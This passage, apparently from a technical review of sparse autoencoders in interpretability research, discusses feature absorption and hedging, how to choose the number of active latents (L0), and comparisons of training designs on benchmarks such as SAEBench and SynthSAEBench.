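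Full absorption causes the opposite error. In the two-feature example, if the dictionary is faithful, the parent's latent fires on every input where the child's latent fires. Under full absorption, the parent's latent fires on none of those inputs, so a search for latents that fire together would miss the hierarchy.

### Can an absorbed code still be correct?

An absorbed dictionary may still correctly describe the model's computation. It can reconstruct the activation perfectly, and the ablations on "short" show that the model uses the S direction inside the "short" latent. A researcher who follows the directions of the active latents instead of relying on their labels would find the correct source of the spelling information.

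It is also hard to show from the activations alone that the absorbed dictionary is wrong. If the child never appears without the parent, the network produces only p and p + c, and both dictionaries describe these equally well. The network might have separate features for "starts with S" and "short", or it might store "short" as a single feature whose direction overlaps with the direction for "starts with S". In the second case, the absorbed dictionary would have the right directions.

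Which is right depends on how later layers use the activation. Removing the S direction from the "short" latent eliminated the latent's effect on spelling, which suggests that the model uses the same S direction for "short" as for other S words. This supports the faithful dictionary, but the test covered only one word in one layer.

Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption could even help researchers find hierarchies, because it leaves a mismatch between the encoder and the decoder. In their proof, a fully absorbed parent's latent has encoder row p − c and decoder column p, while the child's latent has encoder row c and a decoder column that points along p + c. Mismatches can have other causes, so they would only identify candidate hierarchies to check.

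None of this helps someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, for example to flag deceptive text. In the two-feature example, the parent's latent fires only when its feature is present, but it misses one in five of those cases.

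## What happens when too few or too many latents are active

Most comparisons of training rules use the same average L0 for each rule, but the L0 may matter more than the rule. In Bal's toy network, for example, L1 autoencoders matched far more of the true features at a low L0 than at a high one. *Sparse but Wrong* (David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that each set of activations has a correct L0, and that autoencoders trained at other values learn the wrong features.

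### A budget slightly too small

Their simplest experiment uses five features with orthogonal directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other.

A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder from the correct dictionary and trained it with an average L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from the correct solution. The latents for the last four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction, but none of each other's. This component was negative when the correlations were −0.4 and absent when they were zero. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

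In a language model, a latent for cooking might then contain some of the French direction if French texts in the data are often about cooking. It might also contain small negative amounts of the directions for many topics that rarely occur with cooking. Steering along this latent would change all of these at once.

### Why squared error rewards mixing

Suppose French and cooking have directions f and c at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. The French latent fires, but the budget leaves out the cooking latent, so the squared error is 1. Now tilt the French latent slightly towards cooking, along f + tc, rescaled to length one. The error on this input becomes

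(1 − t)² / (1 + t²)

which is 0.80 at t = 0.1. On an input with French alone, the error rises from 0 to t²/(1 + t²), or about 0.01. The tilt therefore saves about 20 times as much on the first input as it costs on the second. For small t, the saving is proportional to t and the cost to t², so some tilt always pays if the budget ever drops cooking while French fires. *Sparse but Wrong* proves this for any number of features at right angles. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

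However, the proof assumes an autoencoder without offsets, where the tilt is always positive. It therefore can't explain why uncorrelated features don't mix, or why mixing is sometimes negative in the experiments, although the paper cites it for the latter. The decoder's offset probably explains both, because it can supply the average amount of cooking that the latents leave out. Tilting the French latent towards cooking then helps only if more cooking than average is missing when the latent fires, and tilting it away helps if less is missing. The mixing therefore has the same sign as the correlation.

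By this reasoning, TopK, which limits the number of active latents on each input, should behave differently from BatchTopK, which limits the total across a batch. BatchTopK applies nearly the same cutoff to every input. If French and cooking are independent, it is equally likely to drop cooking whether or not French is present, so the French latent should not tilt. TopK drops cooking mainly when other features, which can include French, fill the k places. When k is too small, TopK should therefore mix even independent features. This prediction is untested, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected TopK to behave like BatchTopK and didn't test it.

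### When the correct dictionary loses

A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were particularly bad. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an autoencoder with the correct dictionary and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with the wrong latents. The correct dictionary had no fitted offset, which probably widened the gap a little. The trained autoencoders had lower error whenever L0 was below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents barely resembled the features.

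Researchers usually compare training methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0. Such a plot could make a new method that found the correct dictionary look worse than existing methods. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post by the same researchers, concludes that the only valid L0 is the true one. This weakens some of the evidence for Gated, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, because much of that evidence is better reconstruction at an L0 of 128 or less. If the true L0 is higher, part of their advantage could come from mixing features more effectively.

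Whether L0 rises or falls during training also matters. The autoencoder still learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell gradually to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11. Makhzani and Frey's schedule, which starts with a large k and lowers it, is therefore safer than raising k, provided that k doesn't end too low.

### Too few latents

This kind of mixing is called feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, first described it in autoencoders with too few latents. Their simplest example has two features at right angles but only one latent. The first feature is present on 25% of inputs, and the results depend on how the second relates to it:

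- If the features are independent, the latent matches the first feature. The decoder's offset takes on the second feature at a strength of 0.2, which is the share of inputs that contain it.
- If the second feature occurs only with the first, the latent takes on some of the second. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way.
- If the features are positively correlated but each can occur alone, the latent mixes them under a weak L1 penalty. A strong penalty can prevent this, because the mixed latent would also fire on some inputs with only the second feature.
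- If they are negatively correlated, the latent takes on a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

With two latents, the autoencoder learns both features correctly in the two correlated cases. In the hierarchical case, where one feature occurs only with the other, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

| | Absorption | Hedging from too few latents |
|---|---|---|
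| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Main cause | The sparsity rule | The reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | None for at least one feature |
| Effect on the general latent | It stops firing on some inputs, but its decoder column stays correct | Its encoder row and decoder column both take on part of another feature |
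| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

A low L0 can cause both mixing and absorption, and one example in *Sparse but Wrong* doesn't separate the two. In this example, one feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second feature on another 40%, and only one latent can fire per input. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4, while one with a mixed latent has an error of about 0.15. But the second feature never occurs alone, so the two features form a hierarchy. An absorbed dictionary, with one latent for the first feature and another for the sum of both, has no error.

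Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but can increase hedging because their inner dictionaries are small. Absorption subtracts the specific feature's direction from the general latent's encoder row, while hedging adds it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that in a toy hierarchy, giving the inner dictionary's error a quarter of its usual weight made the two effects roughly cancel, and the autoencoder learned nearly perfect features, but they don't expect one weight to suit every latent.

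To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and an unchanged copy on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent's decoder column had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the column should lose that part. They measured how far the old columns moved within the space spanned by the new columns, and compared this with their movement within a space spanned by random directions. In one case, an older latent for "rel", an attribute used to link stylesheets to web pages, lost a component to a new latent for stylesheets.

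On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536. But random directions may be too lenient a baseline, because further training probably moves columns mostly in directions where the activations vary, and the new latents lie in those directions too.

Lowering L0 had only a minor effect on this measure, which seems to conflict with the later work. But adding latents doesn't allow more of them to fire at once, so the test could miss mixing caused by a low L0. The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* treats a low L0 and a small dictionary as two versions of the same shortage. The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary, not only on the activations. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained 25 latents on the data with 50 features, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25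 most common features present per input, though some mixing remained.

### Finding L0 from the decoder

The true L0 of a language model's activations is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes to estimate it from the average similarity between decoder columns:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

If many latents take on part of the same feature, their columns become more alike. Two otherwise unrelated columns that each contain 0.3 of a shared direction have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the same features had to share 40 dimensions, c_dec was still lowest near the true L0.

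Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They also tested the latents on more than 100 classification tasks, with probes that each used only a few latents. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the probes did best near that value. Results were similar on layer 12 of Gemma. Most of the published autoencoders in their survey had an L0 below 100, which would be too low.

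The estimate of 200 is rough because, for Gemma's layer 5, c_dec was almost flat over a long range above 200 and reached its minimum there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for the bend in the curve rather than the minimum. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, alongside any other available tests. The measure also assumes that the true features don't systematically overlap. If the network represents related concepts with similar directions, a correct dictionary would have a higher c_dec than the activations' dimension alone would suggest. Absorption also raises c_dec, because it adds the general feature's direction to the specific latent.

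In principle, training could adjust L0 automatically to minimize c_dec. This worked well on the toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0, and training can overshoot and make L0 too low, after which latents may not recover.

### Why first letters gave a lower answer

The first-letter experiments suggested a much lower L0 for Gemma-2-2B, about 25 to 100 depending on the layer. Dictionary size is unlikely to explain the difference, since those dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

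One likely reason is that the first-letter test scores a single latent, while the probes at layer 12 could combine 16. If a latent for French also partly represents cooking, a probe can subtract the cooking latent to correct for it. A probe can also add several latents that split one concept. The probes therefore measure how well a small group of latents captures a property, but a faithful latent must capture it alone. In this respect the first-letter test is closer to the definition of faithfulness, but it covers only 26 closely related features. Chanin and colleagues warned against inferring an optimal L0 from their averages because the results varied by letter.

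Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found the probing benchmark to be the most reliable of six general tests of autoencoder quality. But when he compared four similar Matryoshka designs using probes with 16 latents, each of three random seeds gave a different winner. This variation matters little when comparing an L0 of 10 with one of 200, but it makes the exact L0 at which scores peak less certain.

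Both tests agree that very low values are harmful, but they disagree about whether an L0 of 50 is already too low.

### One total for many latents

A sparse autoencoder can have the correct average L0 even when individual latents fire at the wrong rates, because a latent that fires too often can offset one that fires too rarely. For example, if two features are present on 30% and 10% of inputs but each of their latents fires on 20%, the average L0 is the same as if both latents fired at the correct rates.

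Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B when they projected activations onto the decoder columns of BatchTopK autoencoders. If a column represents one rare feature, most activations should project onto it only weakly. The projections were widely spread at an L0 of 10 and 2,000, and more concentrated around zero at 200. At 750 they were even more concentrated, but a second group of large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. Their plots pool all the latents, so we can't tell from them which latents were affected or whether this explanation is right.

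JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. At high L0, its latents did much better than BatchTopK's on the probing tasks, and c_dec rose much less. The spread of its thresholds also grew with L0, as we would expect if different latents need different cutoffs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of individual thresholds, because the two methods also differ in training. The JumpReLU recipe, which Conerly and colleagues developed, uses the gradient at the threshold to train the other weights too, while BatchTopK's cutoff receives no gradient.

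In the 50-feature experiment, a wide range of JumpReLU penalties gave an L0 close to the true value of 11, probably because there was a gap between the readings for present and absent features. Moving a threshold within that gap doesn't change which inputs activate the latent, so a somewhat stronger or weaker penalty has little effect. Language models may have many weak features that fill the gap, in which case L0 would change more smoothly with the penalty.

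These results favor controlling each latent's activity separately, but without a fixed target for how often it fires. JumpReLU does this by giving each latent its own threshold and letting its firing frequency follow from the data. A frequency target would help only if it were close to the true frequency of the latent's feature, which is as unknown as the true L0.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose L0 and dictionary size together. They treat the autoencoder as a way to send activations to someone else and prefer the one that needs the fewest bits at a given reconstruction error. The number of bits per activation is at most about

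L0 · (B + log₂ M)

where M is the number of latents and B is the number of bits for each active latent's value. The logarithm is the cost of saying which latent is active. A lower L0 usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the same error, so neither extreme is best.

For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 dimensions directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, but it multiplies B by the logarithm of the dictionary size. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. This dictionary therefore needs about 1.4 times as many bits as the autoencoder, rather than 10 times as many. The comparison is only approximate, because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance and the other two codes are exact.

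On handwritten digits, the shortest description used latents that looked like pen strokes. Denser autoencoders learned small fragments, and sparser ones learned whole digits.

Description length can favor the faithful dictionary when L0 doesn't. In the table with French and English recipes and match reports, each of the two faithful latents fires on half of the inputs. Stating whether each one is active takes 1 bit, so the description length is 2 bits. Adding a third latent for French recipes lowers the average L0 from 1 to 0.75, but each of the three latents then fires on a quarter of the inputs, which raises the description length to 2.43 bits.

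Minimizing description length doesn't by itself prevent absorption. Suppose the general feature is active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. If the code describes each latent separately, the faithful dictionary takes 1.10 bits per input and the absorbed one takes 1.01. If the code mentions the specific latent only when the general one is active, the faithful dictionary takes only 0.99 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest tree-shaped dictionaries partly for this reason.

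Description length compares autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error, but in a dictionary of fixed size the error changes with L0. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore concludes that description length can't be used to select L0 for a given dictionary size. It is still useful for comparing designs. For example, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) holds reconstruction error constant and finds that small groups of latents describe an image model's activations in fewer bits than single latents do.

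### Matching the length of the activation

Another method, top-AFA (short for approximate feature activation), chooses the number of active latents separately for each input. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) base it on the fact that if feature directions have length one and lie at right angles, the squares of the features' strengths add up to the squared length of the activation. Top-AFA adds latents from the largest down until the length of the vector of latent strengths is as close as possible to the length of the activation.

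This equality fails when features overlap. The activation for the French recipe was (2.6, 0.8), whose squared length is 7.4, but the squares of the true strengths, 2 and 1, add up to only 5. To reach 7.4, the autoencoder would have to make the latents stronger or activate others whose features aren't in the input.

The paper proves a limit on this mismatch, but the limit is too loose to help here. It depends on the largest overlap between any two columns, multiplied by the number of latents minus one, and is useful only when that product is well below 1. With the paper's 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, some pair of columns must overlap by at least 0.035, which makes the product at least 429. Positive and negative overlaps may largely cancel on typical inputs, so the approximation could still be more accurate than the limit guarantees.

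Top-AFA activates many latents. With the recommended settings, it produced an L0 of 2,037 to 2,104 on three layers of GPT-2 small. That is more than twice the number of activation dimensions, so excellent reconstruction is little evidence that the latents are right. Ordinary TopK with k = 1,024 reconstructed the activations about as well. In a later comparison, *ClasSAE* (2026), top-AFA produced an L0 of about 1,184, while most of the other methods were at about 380.

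The method still requires choosing a setting, because its loss includes a term that pulls the two lengths together, and the weight of that term affects L0. On layer 6 of GPT-2, raising the weight from 1/128 to 1/16 increased L0 from 315 to 2,344.

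## Comparisons of the training methods on shared tests

Papers that introduce a training method usually compare it with one or two older ones, on models and data chosen for that paper. Two benchmarks apply the same tests to many methods. SAEBench uses language models, whose true features nobody knows, and SynthSAEBench uses synthetic data built from known features.

### Seven designs on language models

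For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealed and Matryoshka autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Pythia-160M. They used dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six L0 targets from 20 to 640. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. These settings make 252 combinations, and the benchmark has "over 200" autoencoders, so most combinations probably had a single training run.

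Besides absorption, SAEBench has seven tests:

- Loss recovered measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions.
- For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent, then uses the description to predict which of 14 passages activate it.
- Sparse probing measures how well a probe can classify texts from one or a few latents, over 35 tasks such as identifying a language or a profession.
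- RAVEL changes one fact through the latents and leaves related facts alone. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender. It sets the latents most related to gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then recognizes professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation sets the latents for one class to zero, which should damage only that class's probe.
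- Unlearning suppresses latents for hazardous biology, which should remove that knowledge and no other.

In the main results, which use the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK recovered the most loss when L0 was below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. Between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal, and only p-annealing and L1 recovered less. Fixing the total number of active latents across a batch is therefore slightly better for reconstruction than fixing the number for every input, but mainly when few latents are active.

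Matryoshka did best on five of the eight tests when L0 was in its usual range of about 40 to 200: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. It uses the same sparsity rule as BatchTopK, so its lead over BatchTopK doesn't come from a different notion of sparsity. Larger dictionaries made most designs worse at spurious correlation removal but generally made Matryoshka better.

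Matryoshka often lost its lead above an L0 of 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the correct L0 for the same layer of the same model is roughly 200, so Matryoshka may lead mainly where every design has too few active latents. Matryoshka also had no advantage in spurious correlation removal on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's poorer handling of the concepts in the test.

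L1 was the worst design on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and both tests that set latents to zero. But in dictionaries of 65,000 latents with an L0 above 200, it had the best scores of all on single-latent probing.

No value of L0 suited every test. Low values often made latents easier to describe, but scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were better at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between the tests. This range is not an estimate of how many features an activation contains.

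### Sixteen thousand known features

*SynthSAEBench* builds its activations from 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. On average, a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbor is about 0.15. Feature frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can occur only with its parent and children of the same parent never occur together. Features also have weak random correlations with each other. The true L0 is 34.

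The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably have fewer latents than the language model has features. Even the best dictionary of this size would lack three-quarters of the features, so some feature hedging is likely. The best L0 should therefore be below 34. The main experiment covers L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each.

The match score compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

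match score = (1/4,096) · Σ |cos(latent, its feature)|

Suppose one latent has a similarity of 0.9 to French and 0.3 to cooking, and another has 0.8 to French and 0.5 to cooking. Both are closest to French, but only one can be matched to it. The best pairing matches the first latent to French and the second to cooking, for a score of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7.

The F1 score measures when latents fire. It compares each latent with the feature nearest to its direction, and several latents may share a feature:

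F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the fraction of the latent's firings where the feature is present, and recall is the fraction of the feature's appearances where the latent fires. In the two-feature example of absorption, the parent's latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89.

Matryoshka had the best match and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction, as on SAEBench. Its highest average F1 was about 0.88. Supervised probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain the information that the autoencoders fail to isolate. Weak false firings may explain part of the gap, because the benchmark counts any latent value above zero as a firing but tunes the threshold for each probe.

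BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. JumpReLU's main advantage is a separate threshold for each feature, which may matter little here because all the features have similar average strengths, between 4 and 5. Raising L0 improved recall and reduced precision for all designs.

Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor match and F1 scores. It selects the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this a fixed number of times. When the same features had to share fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more variance even as its match score fell. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that matching pursuit uses chance overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. It is the only design in the benchmark with a fixed budget of latents for each input, but its results don't count against TopK, because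 TopK selects all its latents in one pass.

L1 did poorly on every measure in a variant with deeper trees. But when the strength of each feature varied widely from input to input, L1 had the best match score of all designs. The paper doesn't explain why. F1 fell for every design in the same experiment, and part of that fall may come from how the benchmark generates its data. With an average strength of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, about 31% of a feature's appearances have a strength of exactly zero, because the benchmark replaces negative strengths with zero. If the benchmark still counts the feature as present on these inputs, as its definition implies, no autoencoder could detect the feature there.

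### Noise and misleading scores

Chanin audited six of the tests available in SAEBench, including a newer probing test called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with different random seeds. He used the variation between runs to calculate how far apart the scores of two autoencoders, each tested once, must be for the difference to be reliable.

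| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The interpretability score looks high partly because ten of the 14 passages are random. If the latent is inactive on all ten, a judge who always answers "no" already scores 0.71.

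A test with low noise can still be invalid, so Chanin also scored 35 autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench* with synthetic versions of three tests. For probing with one latent, the rank correlation was 0.70 with the match score and 0.31 with F1. Targeted probe perturbation with 10 latents had almost no correlation with the match score (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and its correlation fell to −0.64 when it set 500 latents to zero. On Gemma-2-2B, scores for both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal also fell during training when the tests set 500 latents to zero. Chanin recommends against using either test.

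This removes two of Matryoshka's five wins on SAEBench. The other three are more reliable, and its results on known features also favor it. The evidence is not fully independent, because Chanin worked on both benchmarks and the audit.

The audit also suggests why L1 did well. A probe learns its own threshold, so a latent's sparse probing score depends on whether it has the right direction and is largely unaffected by weak false firings, which L1 autoencoders tend to have. L1's win on single-latent probing and its top match score on synthetic data may therefore both reflect good directions, without showing that its latents fire at the right times. But the probing scores fell within a narrow range, and the original test is noisy enough that L1's probing win could be chance.

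Small differences between designs are hard to establish. In Chanin's comparison of four similar Matryoshka designs, only seven of 34 scores showed differences clearly larger than random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The benchmark can support a claim that Matryoshka has less absorption than L1, but a small difference between TopK and BatchTopK on one of its concept tests is weak evidence that either is better.

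Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow report in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) that a variant of TopK outperformed existing designs on SAEBench, but that its gains were marginal on the SAE Probes benchmark, the source of Chanin's most reliable test.

### The latents that contribute most

Most benchmark scores weight every latent equally, although a few latents account for much of the activity. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked latents by their average share of an input's total activation, a measure they call dominance. They evaluated more than 600 autoencoders of the same seven designs as SAEBench. A language model described each latent, then used the description to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fired on them. Random guessing gets the order right 17% of the time.

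| Design | Correct rankings, most dominant quarter | Correct rankings, other latents |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| p-annealing | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| L1 | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% |

BatchTopK and TopK have the largest gaps between dominant and other latents, but BatchTopK's dominant latents still score higher than those of L1, JumpReLU and Gated. Its gap is large because its other latents score even higher. The designs also differed in L0, and Zhang and Wang suspect that JumpReLU and Gated show no significant gap because their default settings gave them a high L0.

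Dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (latents with very similar decoder directions) as the average active latent. Some of these latents split one direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, respectively, and only 7 times together, but adding either latent's direction to the activation changed the model's output in nearly the same way.

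Zhang and Wang suggest that penalties on dead latents may encourage sharding, because these penalties keep more latents alive without raising L0. A uniform frequency target should encourage sharding more strongly, since a common feature would need many latents to cover it. Zhang and Wang didn't test either prediction.

L1 finds the same important latents more consistently than other methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from different random starting points. In every language model tested, 95% to 100% of the 50 most important latents recurred with L1. With TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the most important latents recurred less often than the rest of the dictionary in models where a single direction accounted for at least 93% of the variance. The Gemma models didn't show this problem.

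Penalizing activation size seems to make latents recur. On GPT-2, adding such a penalty to the output values of a Gated autoencoder raised the share of recurring latents from 11% to 98%, while L0 rose only from 56.8 to 59.9. A likely reason is that many sets of latents can reconstruct a large, constantly present quantity with the same L0 but different total activation. An L0 rule doesn't distinguish between these sets, whereas L1 favors the one with the lowest total. This makes the result reproducible, but the network doesn't necessarily use that set.

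### Is there one correct dictionary?

A match score assumes a single correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues question whether autoencoders can find such a list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

One test of completeness is to add latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. In GPT-2 small, adding a latent whose direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Adding a more similar latent usually made the reconstruction worse because it duplicated information already there, so these latents had to replace their counterparts.

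To test whether a sparse autoencoder's latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" decomposed into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to produce a canonical set of units, and they remain unsure whether such units exist. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

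However, autoencoders could produce composite latents even if a correct list of features exists, because a sparsity rule can favor combinations, as with the separate latent for French recipes. Leask and colleagues give a similar example, in which a large dictionary has nine latents for the combinations of three colors and three shapes instead of six for the individual colors and shapes. *SynthSAEBench* supports this point on a larger scale, since no design perfectly recovers the fixed list of features that generated its data. Disagreement between dictionaries is therefore only weak evidence that language models lack a correct list, though it is no evidence that they have one.

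Another reply is to fix the level of detail first. Zhang and Wang define a latent's correctness relative to a chosen set of concepts, so "dog" and "poodle" can both be correct at different levels. Matryoshka autoencoders apply a similar idea in training by learning general and specific latents together. People still have to choose the levels, but the result should depend less on the size of the full dictionary.

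Whether two dictionaries contain the same feature may not have a yes-or-no answer either. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by their directions, when they fire, and their effects on the model's output. They prove that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or have directions at right angles but always fire together, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

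Researchers also measure partial matches by assigning each latent's activity to latents in another dictionary. In two autoencoders trained on the same children's stories, a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" had a counterpart that received 98.75% of its activity. That activity made up only 54.76% of the counterpart's own, so the counterpart covered more than the original latent did. These shares depend on the texts and the similarity measure, and researchers still need causal tests to establish which latent is closer to a feature of the network.

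### What released collections use

According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the public collections Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 both use JumpReLU. Llama Scope uses it for Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemma Scope 2 combines it with a Matryoshka loss and offers versions with a small, medium and large target L0. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists released transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. The Gemma 3 transcoders use JumpReLU, while a set for Gemma 2 2B uses TopK.

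Gemma Scope 2 is also the clearest example of frequency control in a large release. But it combines its penalty on latents that fire often with a squared L0 penalty and nested losses, so a good benchmark score for the collection would not show which of these helped.

### The missing frequency-target test

None of these shared comparisons includes a method that sets how often each latent should fire.

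| Method | What it limits | SAEBench | *SynthSAEBench* | Zhang and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Total activation, through a price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Total number of active latents, through a price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BatchTopK | Total number of active latents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TopK | Active latents on each input | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frequency targets, such as Feature Choice | Inputs on which each latent is active | No | No | No |

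Karvonen and colleagues mention Feature Choice among earlier designs but didn't train it. *SynthSAEBench* cites Ayonrinde's work to support its Zipf-like frequencies but tests neither Feature Choice nor ordinary TopK. Without TopK, it can't show whether fixing the number of active latents on each input recovers known features better or worse than fixing the total across inputs.

*SynthSAEBench* would suit such a test because it gives the true frequency of every feature. With 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, a uniform target would make each latent fire on 0.61% of inputs. A feature present on 40% of inputs would need about 66 latents to cover it, and none of them could have an F1 above 0.03 as a detector of that feature. Quotas equal to the true frequencies would show the best a frequency target could do. Quotas from Ayonrinde's curve, which falls about twice as steeply on a logarithmic scale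 as the benchmark's curve, would show how much a wrong estimate worsens the results.
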